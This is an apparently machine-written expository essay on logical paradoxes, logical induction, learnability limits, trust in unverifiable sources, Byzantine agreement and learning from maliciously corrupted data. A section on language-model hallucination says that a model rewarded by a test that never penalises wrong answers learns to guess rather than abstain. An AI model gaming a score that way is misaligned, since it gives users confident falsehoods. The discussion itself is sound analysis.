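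The proof that suitable credences exist uses a fixed-point theorem. For any set of coherent credences, there is another set that assigns probability 1 to the correct ranges for the first. By the theorem, some set assigns probability 1 to the correct ranges for its own credences. The proof does not show how to compute such a set, whereas a program can carry out logical induction, a later method.

The solution has other limits. R cannot be certain of the general principle that its credences are always right about themselves in this way, since that would lead to a contradiction. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that such credences assign all their probability to structures with infinitely large "numbers", like those in which Gödel's sentence is false. These structures also contain fractions infinitely close to 0.3, which allows R to be uncertain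 about P(V). The original paper concluded that Tarski's result is "in some sense an artifact of the infinite precision" that certainty demands. This seems too strong, because R still cannot be certain of the principle that its own credences follow.

### Can incoherent credences be rational?

A standard argument for coherence is that it makes credences more accurate. One can measure inaccuracy by squaring each credence's distance from 1 if the statement is true, or from 0 if it is false, and adding the squares. In 1998 James Joyce proved, for measures like this one, that for any incoherent credences there are others that are more accurate whatever the facts are. Michael Caie argued in a 2013 paper (abstract on PhilPeople) that coherence does not always serve accuracy best. Joyce's argument treats the facts as fixed, but the facts may depend on the credences.

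In the example of the employee with the insecure boss, let x be her credence that she will get the promotion and y her credence that she will not. If x is at least 0.5, she will not get it, and her inaccuracy is x² + (1 − y)². This is lowest, at 0.25, when x = 0.5 and y = 1. If x is below 0.5, she will get it, and her inaccuracy is (1 − x)² + y², which is always above 0.25. So her most accurate credences are 0.5 and 1, although the laws of probability require them to add up to 1. Her most accurate coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, with an inaccuracy of 0.5.

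Campbell-Moore rejects this way of judging credences. She shows that it can also require negative credences, or different credences in logically equivalent statements, and that its results depend on how inaccuracy is measured. She proposes instead judging possible credences by how accurate they seem in light of the employee's current ones.

Carr replies with an example in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*. A reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. Suppose that Bayes' rule then gives you a credence of 0.5. This has an expected squared error of 0.25, while a credence of 1 or 0 would guarantee the predicted outcome and so have no error. Someone who cared only about accuracy would therefore switch to 1 or 0, with no preference between them. Carr concludes that rational belief is not a matter of choosing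 credences for the accuracy they will bring about. Carr accepts that, as a result, we can no longer justify coherence by saying that belief aims at the truth.

Carr's reply is convincing because you have no more evidence that you will succeed than that you will fail. The employee's incoherent credences have a similar defect, since her credence of 0.5 improves her score by ensuring that the boss turns her down, not by reflecting evidence about what the boss will do.

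But rejecting Caie's conclusion doesn't settle what the employee should believe. If she knows her own credences exactly, no coherent credence is stable. If her credence that she will get the promotion is 0.5 or above, she can be certain that she won't get it, and if it is below 0.5, she can be certain that she will. Andy Egan and Adam Elga suggested in 2005 that someone in her position should not believe the boss's rule. As Campbell-Moore notes, this advice doesn't work for a sentence like V, because the equivalence between V and "P(V) is less than 0.3" follows from arithmetic.

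### How much ordinary knowledge these sentences affect

These paradoxes do not affect most of what people want to know. Whether a drug works or a number is prime does not depend on what R thinks. Fitch's proof shows that nobody can know the statement "the drug works, and nobody ever knows that it does", but it does not rule out finding out whether the drug works.

Forecasts are more exposed to this problem because people react to them, but a forecast can influence events and still be right. Suppose a forecaster announces that x per cent of drivers will use a bridge, and 80 − 0.6x per cent then do. An announcement of 50 per cent will come true. There is always some announcement that will come true, as long as the result changes gradually with the announcement. In the employee's case, no credence matches the outcome, because the boss's decision changes abruptly at 0.5. The yoga student has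 the opposite problem, since every credence matches the chance it produces.

The most important blindspots concern a reasoner's own mistakes. R cannot know "I believe p, but p is false" for any particular p, at least while its beliefs are consistent. It can know that it has been wrong before, and it can have good reason to think that some of its present beliefs are false without knowing which ones. The preface paradox starts from this second possibility. Another reasoner may know which belief is false and tell R, but if R is convinced, it will give up the belief, and the statement about its mistake will no longer be true.

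## Revising guesses and assigning probabilities where proof fails

A reasoner that can give up a belief can reach right answers it couldn't reach otherwise. No program can give a correct and final answer to every question about whether a program stops. But a very simple program ends up with the right answer to each such question if it can change its answers.

### Answers that may change

To guess whether a program P ever stops, the guesser first answers "never stops" and then runs P. If P stops, the guesser changes its answer to "stops". If P runs forever, the first answer was right. The guesser therefore ends up with the right answer for every program and changes its answer at most once.

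Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold described computation in the limit in 1965, and *Discrete Transfinite Computation* (2014) places it directly after the halting problem. Putnam called a property a trial and error predicate if a program can make an endless series of guesses about each case and the guesses eventually settle on the right answer. *Computing in the Limit* (2013) says this differs from ordinary computation only in when the search ends. An ordinary program returns the first result that passes a test, while a computation in the limit returns the last of finitely many guesses.

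Some questions need more changes of answer. To find out whether exactly one of two programs stops, a guesser can start with "no", switch to "yes" when one program stops, and go back to "no" if the other stops too.

*Hypercomputation* (2012) applies the method to Goldbach's conjecture. A program tests the even numbers in order (4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5 and so on) and stops if it reaches one that is not the sum of two primes. As long as the search continues, the guesser answers that the conjecture is true. Suppose the search has passed a trillion. The guesser may have been right from the start, in which case it will never change its answer, or it may be wrong because the first counterexample is a little further on. The results so far would be exactly the same in both cases.

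The guesser can tell that the answer "stops" is final. It can sometimes tell that "never stops" is final too, because PA proves that many programs run forever. But no program can always recognise when "never stops" is final, since such a program would solve the halting problem. The guesser ends up with a true answer in every case, but its grounds aren't always good enough to count as knowledge.

A reasoner that may withdraw statements can also reach a complete set of answers about arithmetic, though not an entirely true one. It can go through all the statements of arithmetic in a fixed order and accept each one unless it finds a contradiction with PA and the earlier statements it has accepted, in which case it accepts the negation. It may find a contradiction late and have to revise many later answers, but each answer changes only finitely often. If PA is consistent, the final answers are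 consistent and settle every statement, but some of them are false. For example, if the statement that PA is inconsistent comes first, the reasoner accepts it and never withdraws it, because PA cannot refute it. A different order would not make all the answers true, because a formula of arithmetic can define the final answers, and by Tarski's theorem no such formula defines exactly the true statements.

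Even this kind of reasoner cannot determine in general whether a program stops on every input. For example, one program halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture is that this program stops on every positive whole number. Starting from 5, it gives 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. But if it runs forever from some other number, running it for a finite time will not show this.

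No guesser can settle on the right answer for every program. Suppose one could. A programmer could then write a program D that runs the guesser on D itself. On input k, D checks the guesser's successive answers, starting with the kth, and stops at the first "no".

- If the guesser settles on "yes", all of its answers after some point are "yes". D then runs forever on any input beyond that point, so it does not stop on every input.
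- If the guesser settles on "no", D will find a "no" whatever its input is, so it stops on every input.

The guesser is wrong in both cases. *On the Sizes of DPDAs, PDAs, LBAs* (2015) states that a guesser can reach an answer in the limit if and only if a program could compute it using a complete table of which programs stop on which inputs. The table would show whether the Collatz program stops on any particular number, but there are infinitely many numbers to look up.

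### Why probability demands certainty in theorems

The guesser gives the same answer whether a program has been running for a second or a century. Credences allow finer distinctions, but the standard laws of probability don't permit uncertainty about mathematics.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) distinguishes two reasons why someone might be unsure what a computer will output. The output may depend on a coin toss the person did not see, which they cannot work out by thinking. Or the computer may be calculating whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which the person could work out by thinking alone. Bayes' rule covers only the first kind of uncertainty.

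Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. This follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7". By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A person must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not calculated the digit breaks these laws by assigning a probability of 0.1 to its being a 7, even though that seems sensible.

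The usual defence of these laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This defence is less convincing for mathematics. A bookmaker who knows the digit can win money from the person with a credence of 0.1, but losing a bet to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality. A more lenient rule would require B to be at least as probable as A only after someone has proved that A implies B. But as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, this leaves open what credence to have before there is a proof.

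Certainty might still be a good ideal to approximate, but Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* how far out of reach it is. They first consider a framework from 1982 in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. No formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities, so no program can compute them. If a formula could define them, "A has probability 1" would define truth in arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

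Mercier and colleagues then weaken the framework by basing it on provability instead of truth. Formulas of arithmetic can define some of the resulting probabilities, but programs still cannot compute them. Suppose a program could calculate, to within 0.1, a probability for every statement that was 1 for the theorems of PA and 0 for the statements PA refutes. It could then solve the consistent guessing problem, which no program can solve, by guessing that a given program accepts whenever the calculated probability of "this program accepts" is above 0.5.

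### Credences as market prices

Logical induction gets around this obstacle by calculating a series of credences that improve over time. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.75 is a price of 75 cents. The market has three parts:

- A deductive process proves more theorems each day. For example, by day n it may have found every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.
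- A program sets a price for every statement each day.
- Traders buy and sell shares at those prices. An efficient trader is a program whose time to produce its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the deductive process proves the statement, every share is worth a dollar, so the trader's total profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. The trader risked only what it spent on shares before the proof appeared.

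A trader can also make money from statements that are never proved. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B on its own. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each, for a total of 5 dollars. At least one of the statements is true, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit. A loss or gain is possible if it is consistent with the theorems found so far. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

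Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can run such a market. Their program lists all the efficient traders and merges them into a single firm. Each trader gets a limited budget, and traders later in the list make up a smaller part of the firm. Each day, the program looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. These prices exist because traders' orders must change gradually as prices change. If the firm would buy a share at one price and sell it at a higher one, there is a price in between at which it does neither. The firm can gain at most a dollar in total. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no efficient trader can exploit it.

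### What a logical inductor comes to believe

The price of every statement converges, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying it low and selling it high. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every statement that the axioms disprove.

Prices can become accurate long before proofs are available. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this in general, and each run takes much longer than the one before. The market's price on day n for "the nth output is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1, even if the nth run would take a million years. If no efficient method can predict very late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as the digits get later.

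If a statement is independent of the axioms, its price settles strictly between 0 and 1. The price cannot fall to 0, because a trader with 1 dollar could then exploit the market. The trader would buy a share for 50 cents when the price fell below 1/2, another for 25 cents when it fell below 1/4, and so on, collecting infinitely many shares for a total of 1 dollar. Each share might still be worth a dollar, since the axioms never refute the statement.

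A logical inductor based on PA therefore never becomes certain that PA is consistent, but it does become confident that nobody will find a contradiction soon. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to "no PA proof with f(n) or fewer symbols reaches a contradiction" approaches 1 as n increases.

The simple guesser seems to do better, because it settles on the true answer that a search for contradictions in PA will never stop. But it only answers questions about whether programs stop, and its answers don't have to be consistent with credences in other statements. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a computable method whose credences obey the laws of probability in the limit cannot also approach certainty in every true generalisation as it checks more of that generalisation's cases.

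Logical inductors can also handle statements about their own prices. For each day n, let Xₙ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of Xₙ on day n is below 80 cents". If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would profit by buying it; if the price were clearly above, the sentence would be false and they would profit by selling it. As n grows, the price of Xₙ on day n therefore approaches 80 cents, and efficient traders cannot predict which side of 80 cents it will be on.

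This resembles the 2013 result in which a reasoner has a credence of exactly 0.3 in the sentence V, but a logical inductor doesn't have to remain uncertain. Once day n is over, anyone can calculate that day's price and check whether Xₙ is true, and the price of Xₙ then moves towards 0 or 1. A logical inductor also learns to trust its later credences, in that its present credence in a statement approaches the average of the credences it expects to have later. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the trust falls short of certainty that every later belief will be true.

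All these guarantees concern the long run. A logical inductor would still be one if someone set all its prices to 0 on day 23, or on any finite number of days. There is also no computable bound on how long a theorem's price takes to get close to 1. Such a bound would give a deadline for the price to come within any chosen distance of 1. A program could then search for a proof of a statement while also checking whether its price was still too low after a deadline. The price of a statement that is not a theorem settles below 1, so it would eventually miss a deadline. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the program could decide which statements are theorems, which is impossible.

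Garrabrant and colleagues begin by asking how much a partial result about gaps between primes should raise someone's credence that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. With logical induction, they show that a program can eventually form sensible credences about such questions. They accept that their algorithm is impractical, and their result does not determine what credence a mathematician should have today.

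### Sequences that defeat a given learner

Learning from data has a limit much like the one on deciding which programs stop. In 1963 Putnam proved that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a universal logic of induction. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the proof.

A predictor takes a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for each possible next digit. For any predictor, we can construct a sequence by always choosing a digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 0.5. The predictor never learns this sequence, which is computable if the predictor is.

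For example, Laplace's rule of succession says that if k of the first n digits were 1s, the next digit has a probability of (k + 1) / (n + 2) of being a 1. Suppose we always choose the digit that is less likely under this rule, or 0 when both are equally likely. The probability of a 1 starts at 1/2, so we choose 0. It falls to 1/3, so we choose 1, which returns it to 1/2. The resulting sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. This pattern is simple, but Laplace's rule can't learn it because it ignores the order of the digits. A better predictor would learn this sequence but fail on a more complicated one chosen the same way.

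A weighted average of all computable predictors, which Ray Solomonoff considered in 1964, would avoid this problem. Each predictor starts with a positive weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. Predictors that do well gain weight as the data come in. If we measure a prediction's loss as log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to what happened, the average does almost as well as any predictor in it. For example, if a predictor starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the average's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most log₂ 1,024 = 10, however long the sequence is. This is because the average gives the sequence at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the predictor gives it.

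But the average is not computable. If it were, Putnam's construction would produce a computable sequence that it failed to predict, even though one of the predictors in the average gets every digit of that sequence right. A predictor must give an answer after every possible sequence, and no program can list all such predictors without including some programs that get stuck. Solomonoff and Leonid Levin also developed a version that allows programs to get stuck, which a program can approximate from below. Sterkenburg argues that a more general form of Putnam's argument defeats this version as well.

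Even the ideal average's predictions are guaranteed to approach the right probabilities only if the data come from a computable process, possibly with some randomness. Sterkenburg notes that it is hard to assess whether everything in nature comes from such a process.

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that a computable predictor can still be very powerful but cannot also be simple. This follows from Putnam's construction, in which a program for the sequence that defeats a predictor needs only the predictor's code and a few extra lines. So a predictor that can learn every sequence produced by programs of up to a million bits must itself be about a million bits long or more. Such a predictor exists, because there are only finitely many programs up to that length and it could contain a list of the ones that produce endless sequences.

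Legg also found that incompleteness limits what anyone can prove about powerful predictors. Suppose a sound system such as ZFC could prove, for every length n, that some particular predictor learns all sequences from programs of up to n bits. A short program could search the proofs for such a predictor and then run it. This short program would be as powerful as the predictor it found, which is impossible if n is large enough. ZFC therefore cannot prove that any particular predictor exceeds a certain level of power. A predictor's record could still give people good evidence of its power.

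These results do not imply that a reasoner's predictions will fail on the sequences it encounters. Constructing a sequence that makes them fail requires the predictor's code, or another way to learn its predictions, and enough computing power to keep up with it. Someone trying to outwit a forecasting program might have both, but whether it rains tomorrow does not depend on the forecast.

More computing power does not remove every obstacle of this kind. In 2008 David Wolpert proved a theorem about devices that infer each other's answers, and it applies even to devices that could solve the halting problem. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a device that can be set to a question and then shows "yes" or "no". Alice sets hers to "Will Bob's device show yes?", and Bob sets his to "Will Alice's device show no?" Alice's device is right only if the two answers match, and Bob's is right only if they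 differ. So if Alice and Bob can choose their questions independently, the devices cannot both be reliable about each other. One device may still be reliable about the other, and both may be reliable about everything else.

### Must language models make things up?

Several writers have used similar arguments to claim that language models must sometimes hallucinate, or produce false or invented statements. Karpowicz (2025) summarises some of these arguments in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* before presenting a different one.

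In 2024 Xu and others defined hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a computable function that gives the right answers. They proved that no model can learn every such function, and concluded that hallucination is inevitable. But the function that a model fails to learn may not correspond to anything people ask, which is also a weakness of the general claim about learning based on Putnam's sequences. The definition is also very broad. If the right answer is "Paris", it counts the reply "I don't know" as a hallucination, even though the model has not made anything up.

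In another 2024 paper, Banerjee and others appeal to Gödel. According to Karpowicz, they argue that a model cannot verify its answers because its training data are incomplete. But the data are incomplete only in that they leave out some facts, and Gödel's theorem is not about that kind of incompleteness.

Statistics provides a better argument. Karpowicz reports that Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024 that a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate at least equal to the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. This is plausible for facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. A later paper by Kalai and others links a model's errors to the difficulty of telling valid statements from invalid ones, and finds that ordinary training produces errors when the data are too sparse or the patterns too complex. These are limits on learning from particular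 data, so more data could reduce the errors, but it would not make Peano arithmetic complete.

A system that doesn't know an answer can abstain instead of inventing one. Whether it does so depends partly on how people reward it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while abstaining scores 0. A system trained to do well on that test will learn to guess. If each wrong answer instead loses three points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p). This is positive only if p is above 0.75, so abstaining has the better expected score when the system is less certain than that. Abstaining avoids false answers but makes the system less useful, and entirely useless if it abstains on everything.

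Karpowicz argues that there is a conflict even if a model has learned perfectly. The paper treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each trying to influence the answer with what it knows. It then proves that if the parts compete over the same fact, no way of combining them can have all four of these properties:

- It reports what the parts know truthfully.
- It adds no confidence beyond what they supply.
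- It gives every relevant part a reason to contribute.
- It produces the best answer that their knowledge allows.

The theorem does not imply that the answer will be false. Karpowicz gives the example of a model that has information about trade negotiations between two countries but not about their outcome. It can invent an agreement, but it can also report the information it has and mark the outcome as unknown. The second answer may disappoint the user, but it contains nothing false.

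The paper also examines transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and finds that the combined answer can be more confident than the separate contributions. Suppose two parts of a model each give a word odds of 4 to 1 over its only rival. Adding their scores multiplies the odds, which gives 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94 instead of 0.8. This confidence is justified if the parts drew on independent evidence and the words were equally likely to begin with, because Bayes' rule then also gives 16 to 1. If both parts relied on the same evidence, the odds should have stayed at 4 to 1.

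Karpowicz compares these results with Gödel's theorems but calls the comparison speculation, not a premise or consequence of the proofs. The paper concludes that, in the worst case, nothing inside a model can certify that an answer is true, because the facts lie outside the model. If people supply outside evidence, a program can in some cases check whether the answer follows from it, but an answer that passes the check can still be false if the evidence is wrong.

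## What a reasoner can learn from sources it cannot check

A reasoner gets most of its outside evidence from sources such as witnesses, newspapers and thermometers. It can check some of what they report, but it cannot trace every report back to the event behind it. It can still learn from these sources, and how much it learns depends on how likely it would have been to receive the same report if the report were false.

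### Independent sources and copies

Suppose a source is reliable with probability 0.9. A reliable source answers every yes-or-no question correctly, while an unreliable one says yes half the time, whatever the truth is. The source says yes to a true claim with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and to a false claim with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A yes from this source therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19.

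A yes from a source that is right 95% of the time is not enough to make a very unlikely claim probable. A credence of 0.01 corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, a yes raises these to 19 to 99, a credence of about 0.16. Out of 10,000 such claims, 100 are true and 9,900 are false, and the source says yes to 95 of the true ones and 495 of the false ones.

If a second, independent source also says yes, the credence rises to about 0.78, and a third yes raises it to about 0.99. Sources are independent here if, once we assume the claim is true or assume it is false, one source's answer doesn't change how the others are likely to answer. A newspaper that prints whatever the first source said is not independent. It would have printed yes whether or not the claim was true, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a thousand such newspapers would leave the credence at 0.16.

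A reasoner often cannot tell whether one source copied another. Suppose there is an even chance that the second source repeated the first, and that otherwise it answered independently. After a yes from the first source, the second says yes with probability 0.975 if the claim is true and 0.525 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.9, so the second yes raises the credence from 0.16 to 0.26, rather than to 0.78 as it would if the sources were known to be independent. Not knowing where reports come from therefore removes much of the value of having several, even if each source is as reliable as before.

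A reasoner can also learn how reliable a source is without knowing how it works. Suppose the reasoner asks the source ten questions whose answers it already knows. An unreliable source of the kind described above has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. If the source passes, the odds that it is reliable rise from 9 to 1 to 9,216 to 1, and its next yes has a likelihood ratio of more than 18,000. But this calculation assumes unreliable sources make their mistakes at random.

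### The chance of a deceiver

Someone who wants to mislead a reasoner can answer every test question correctly and lie only when it matters. Suppose that if a claim is false, there is a probability q that a deceiver has arranged for the reasoner to receive exactly the evidence it has. That evidence then has a probability of at least q if the claim is false and at most 1 if it is true, so its likelihood ratio in favor of the claim is at most 1/q. If q is 0.01, the ratio is at most 100, and the evidence can raise a credence of 0.01 to no more than about 0.5.

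A small chance of deception greatly weakens the evidence from the three sources that raised the credence to 0.99. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one person controls all three and makes them say yes whether or not the claim is true. The probability of three yeses is then about 0.86 if the claim is true and 0.0101 if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls from 6,859 to about 85, which lowers the credence to 0.46.

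Adding more sources of the same kind doesn't help, and eventually makes things worse. Suppose that 100 sources all say yes, with the same 1% chance that one deceiver controls them all. If honest sources are each wrong one time in twenty, about five of them would usually dissent from a true claim, and all 100 would agree on it only about 0.6% of the time. The agreement is therefore more likely to come from the deceiver, and the credence ends up at about 0.016, hardly above where it began. This result depends on the error rate, since unanimous agreement would not be suspicious if honest sources were almost never wrong.

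The limit of 1/q applies only to evidence that the deceiver could have faked. A person who controls three newspapers may have no access to court records, and a deceiver who can also forge those records is less likely to exist. A reasoner worried about deception should therefore look for a source that would be hard for the same deceiver to fake, not just another newspaper.

### Hypotheses that no observation can separate

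In 1641 René Descartes imagined a demon powerful enough to deceive him about the whole external world. In modern versions, a computer feeds experiences to a brain in a vat, or the whole visible world is a simulation. Such a deceiver could falsify every source a reasoner has.

If every possible observation is as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, the likelihood ratio is always 1 and no observation can change the odds between them. A reasoner that starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the demon will still have those odds after a lifetime of observation. Greater intelligence does not help, because a more intelligent reasoner would calculate the same ratio.

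Only a carefully specified demon hypothesis is immune to the evidence in this way. A demon that produced experiences at random would almost certainly not produce an orderly world in which dropped cups always fall, so the order people observe is strong evidence against such a demon. A sceptic has to suppose that the demon imitates the ordinary world in every detail. Because a demon could do many other things, this hypothesis can have only part of the credence a reasoner gives to demons in general.

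A common reply to the sceptic is that the ordinary hypothesis is simpler. The demon has to work out what the ordinary world would look like, so a description of the demon's activity includes a description of that world as well as the demon. One way to account for simplicity is to halve a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra binary digit needed to describe it. If describing the demon takes 20 extra digits, the demon hypothesis starts out about a million times less probable than the ordinary one.

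This reply has two weaknesses. The number of extra digits depends on the language of the description, and no observation can show that the simpler hypothesis is more likely to be true. Simple theories have a good record of predicting what people observe, but the demon hypothesis makes the same predictions as its simpler rival. Simplicity is therefore a reason to choose starting odds that favor the simpler hypothesis. Choosing even odds instead may be unreasonable, but it does not contradict the evidence or the laws of probability.

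G. E. Moore's reply was more direct. In a 1939 lecture he held up his hands, said that here was one hand and here was another, and concluded that external things exist. The sceptic argues that Moore cannot know he has hands unless he can rule out the demon, which he can't. Moore answered such arguments by saying he was more certain of such ordinary facts than of the sceptic's premises. This reply is legitimate because a valid argument only rules out accepting its premises while rejecting its conclusion. One can still either accept the conclusion or give up a premise.

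Seeing his hands gives Moore no evidence against the demon, though. If he has hands, he is not a handless brain in a vat, so his credence that he has hands cannot be higher than his credence that he is not such a brain. If the vat hypothesis includes the experience of seeing two hands, having that experience does not count against it. Moore must already have been confident that nobody was deceiving him before he looked. His reply can reassure someone who already considers the demon very unlikely, but it gives others no reason to think so.

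These hypotheses lead to the same forecasts, so for most purposes it doesn't matter which one a reasoner chooses. The choice does matter for questions about things the reasoner will not observe, such as whether the people it meets have feelings.

### Checking the checkers

Most real deceivers are much less powerful than Descartes' demon, and most false reports are honest mistakes, so checking sources is worthwhile. But every check relies on something else. A person can test a thermometer against a second one, and test the second one in melting ice, but the ice test assumes that the ice is pure and that the person reads the scale correctly. A chain of checks must go on forever, return to an earlier step, or stop at something unchecked. Some ancient sceptics concluded that people should suspend judgement about everything.

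That conclusion does not follow for a reasoner that uses credences, because an imperfect check is still useful. If each check detects 90% of faults, independently of the others, then one check misses 10%, two miss 1%, and three miss 0.1%. But if 2% of faults are undetectable by any check, perhaps because all the checkers rely on the same incorrect manual, at least 2% will get through however many checks people add. The regress therefore leaves some doubt, and how much depends on what the checks have in common.

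Experiments help because the reasoner chooses what to test. Suppose it can see a room only through a video feed, and wonders if the feed is an old recording. It can pick a random number from one to ten and ask the person in the room to hold up that many fingers. A recording would match one request by luck one time in ten, and six in a row one time in a million. Six correct responses therefore have a likelihood ratio of a million in favour of a live person over a recording. But a computer that generates the picture on the spot would pass just as easily, so the responses are no evidence against that possibility.

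To sign a message digitally, the sender uses a secret key to compute a number from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that number. As far as anyone knows, forging a signature without the secret key would take too long to be practical. A valid signature is therefore strong evidence that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text. To conclude that this person was the sender, the recipient still has to obtain the right public key and trust that nobody has stolen the secret one. The signature is not evidence that the text is true, since people can sign false statements.

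### How many traitors a group can tolerate

Signatures are most useful when people pass on what others have told them. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. Some of these generals, possibly including the commander, may be traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Generals who can send only unsigned messages can guarantee this only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal.

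To see why three generals cannot cope with one traitor, suppose that the first lieutenant is ordered to attack, but the second tells him that the commander said "retreat". If the second lieutenant is the traitor, the commander is loyal and the first lieutenant must attack. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have sent the lieutenants different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who was ordered to retreat must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

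Adding a fourth general solves the problem if there is still only one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they share the same three reports and reach the same decision. In general, coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals. Lamport and colleagues also show that reaching approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other, is no easier.

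With signatures that nobody can forge, the generals can cope with any number of traitors. The second lieutenant can no longer invent an order, because he would have to show the commander's signature on it. If the commander signs two different orders, the loyal lieutenants can show them to each other, recognise that he is a traitor, and do what they agreed on for such cases. But if a treacherous commander sends everybody the same disastrous order, they may all obey it. Signatures let a group establish what a source said, but the group needs other evidence to find out whether the source was right.

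### Learning a rule from corrupted examples

A reasoner that learns from examples may not know which ones somebody has tampered with. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a limit on how accurate any such learner can be. It can guarantee an error rate below ε, whatever the examples are like, only if the share of corrupted examples is less than ε / (1 + ε). For an error rate of 10%, fewer than 1 in 11 examples can be corrupted. The limit applies even to a learner with unlimited computing power and unlimited examples.

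The proof describes two rules that would lead to the same data. Suppose a learner must tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. White mushrooms are certainly edible and black ones certainly poisonous. Either the red ones are edible and the brown ones poisonous, or the reverse.

- If red mushrooms are edible, 90% of the genuine examples of edible mushrooms are white and 10% are red. Someone corrupts 1 example in 11 by labelling a brown mushroom edible. Out of every 11 mushrooms with the label "edible", on average 9 are white, 1 is red and 1 is brown.
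- If brown mushrooms are edible, 90% of the genuine examples are white and 10% are brown. This time the corrupted example is a red mushroom. Again, out of every 11 mushrooms with the label "edible", 9 are white, 1 is brown and 1 is red.

The examples of poisonous mushrooms match in the same way, with black in place of white. Like the first lieutenant, who has to act without knowing which of two people is lying, the learner can only guess which rule is right. If it guesses wrong, it will misjudge 10% of edible mushrooms and 10% of poisonous ones. But unlike the lieutenant, it will still judge most mushrooms correctly, because nobody has tampered with the evidence about white and black ones.

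Random mistakes do much less harm than deliberate ones. If someone labels 30% of mushrooms wrongly at random, mushrooms of each colour are still labelled correctly 70% of the time, so a learner with enough examples can be almost certain of the rule. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient methods can reach any desired accuracy as long as the rate of random mislabelling is clearly below one half. When an adversary chooses the errors, the lowest error rate any learner can achieve is roughly the share of corrupted data.

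A learner only just within the limit also needs a great many examples. According to *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, once the distance to the limit is small, the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of that distance, so halving the distance roughly quadruples the number. Kearns and Li show that a learner well within the limit, with less than ε/4 of its data corrupt and finitely many possible rules, can simply choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, although finding that rule may take a very long time.

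The kind of example matters too. A learner may see only examples that fit a rule. If the rule is a list of required features chosen from n possible features, Kearns and Li prove that such a learner can tolerate only a share of corrupted examples below ε / (n − 1), where ε is the target error rate. With 101 possible features and a target error rate of 10%, that limit is 1 in 1,000.

### When most of the data are false

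Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) show in *Learning from Untrusted Data* that a reasoner can often produce a short list of answers that includes one close to the right answer, even if most of the data are false. It may be unable to tell which answer is right even when only half of the data are false, because the false half can look exactly like genuine data about a different answer.

Suppose that 1,000 people report the depth of a lake at a certain point. At least 300 of them are honest and give depths within half a metre of the truth, and the rest may say anything. The liars could form two more groups of 300 around other depths, but there are not enough people for a fourth group. A reasoner that looks for tight groups of 300 reports will therefore find at most three separate ones, and one of them is close to the truth. Liars who scatter their answers will not form a group, and those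 who stay close to the honest reports can shift the estimate only slightly.

The reasoner can then choose between the groups by measuring the depth once itself. Charikar and colleagues give efficient methods for much harder versions of this problem, with many unknown quantities. The number of verified data points needed to pick the right answer from a list grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. A very small verified set can therefore make a large untrusted one useful, though somebody still has to check some data.

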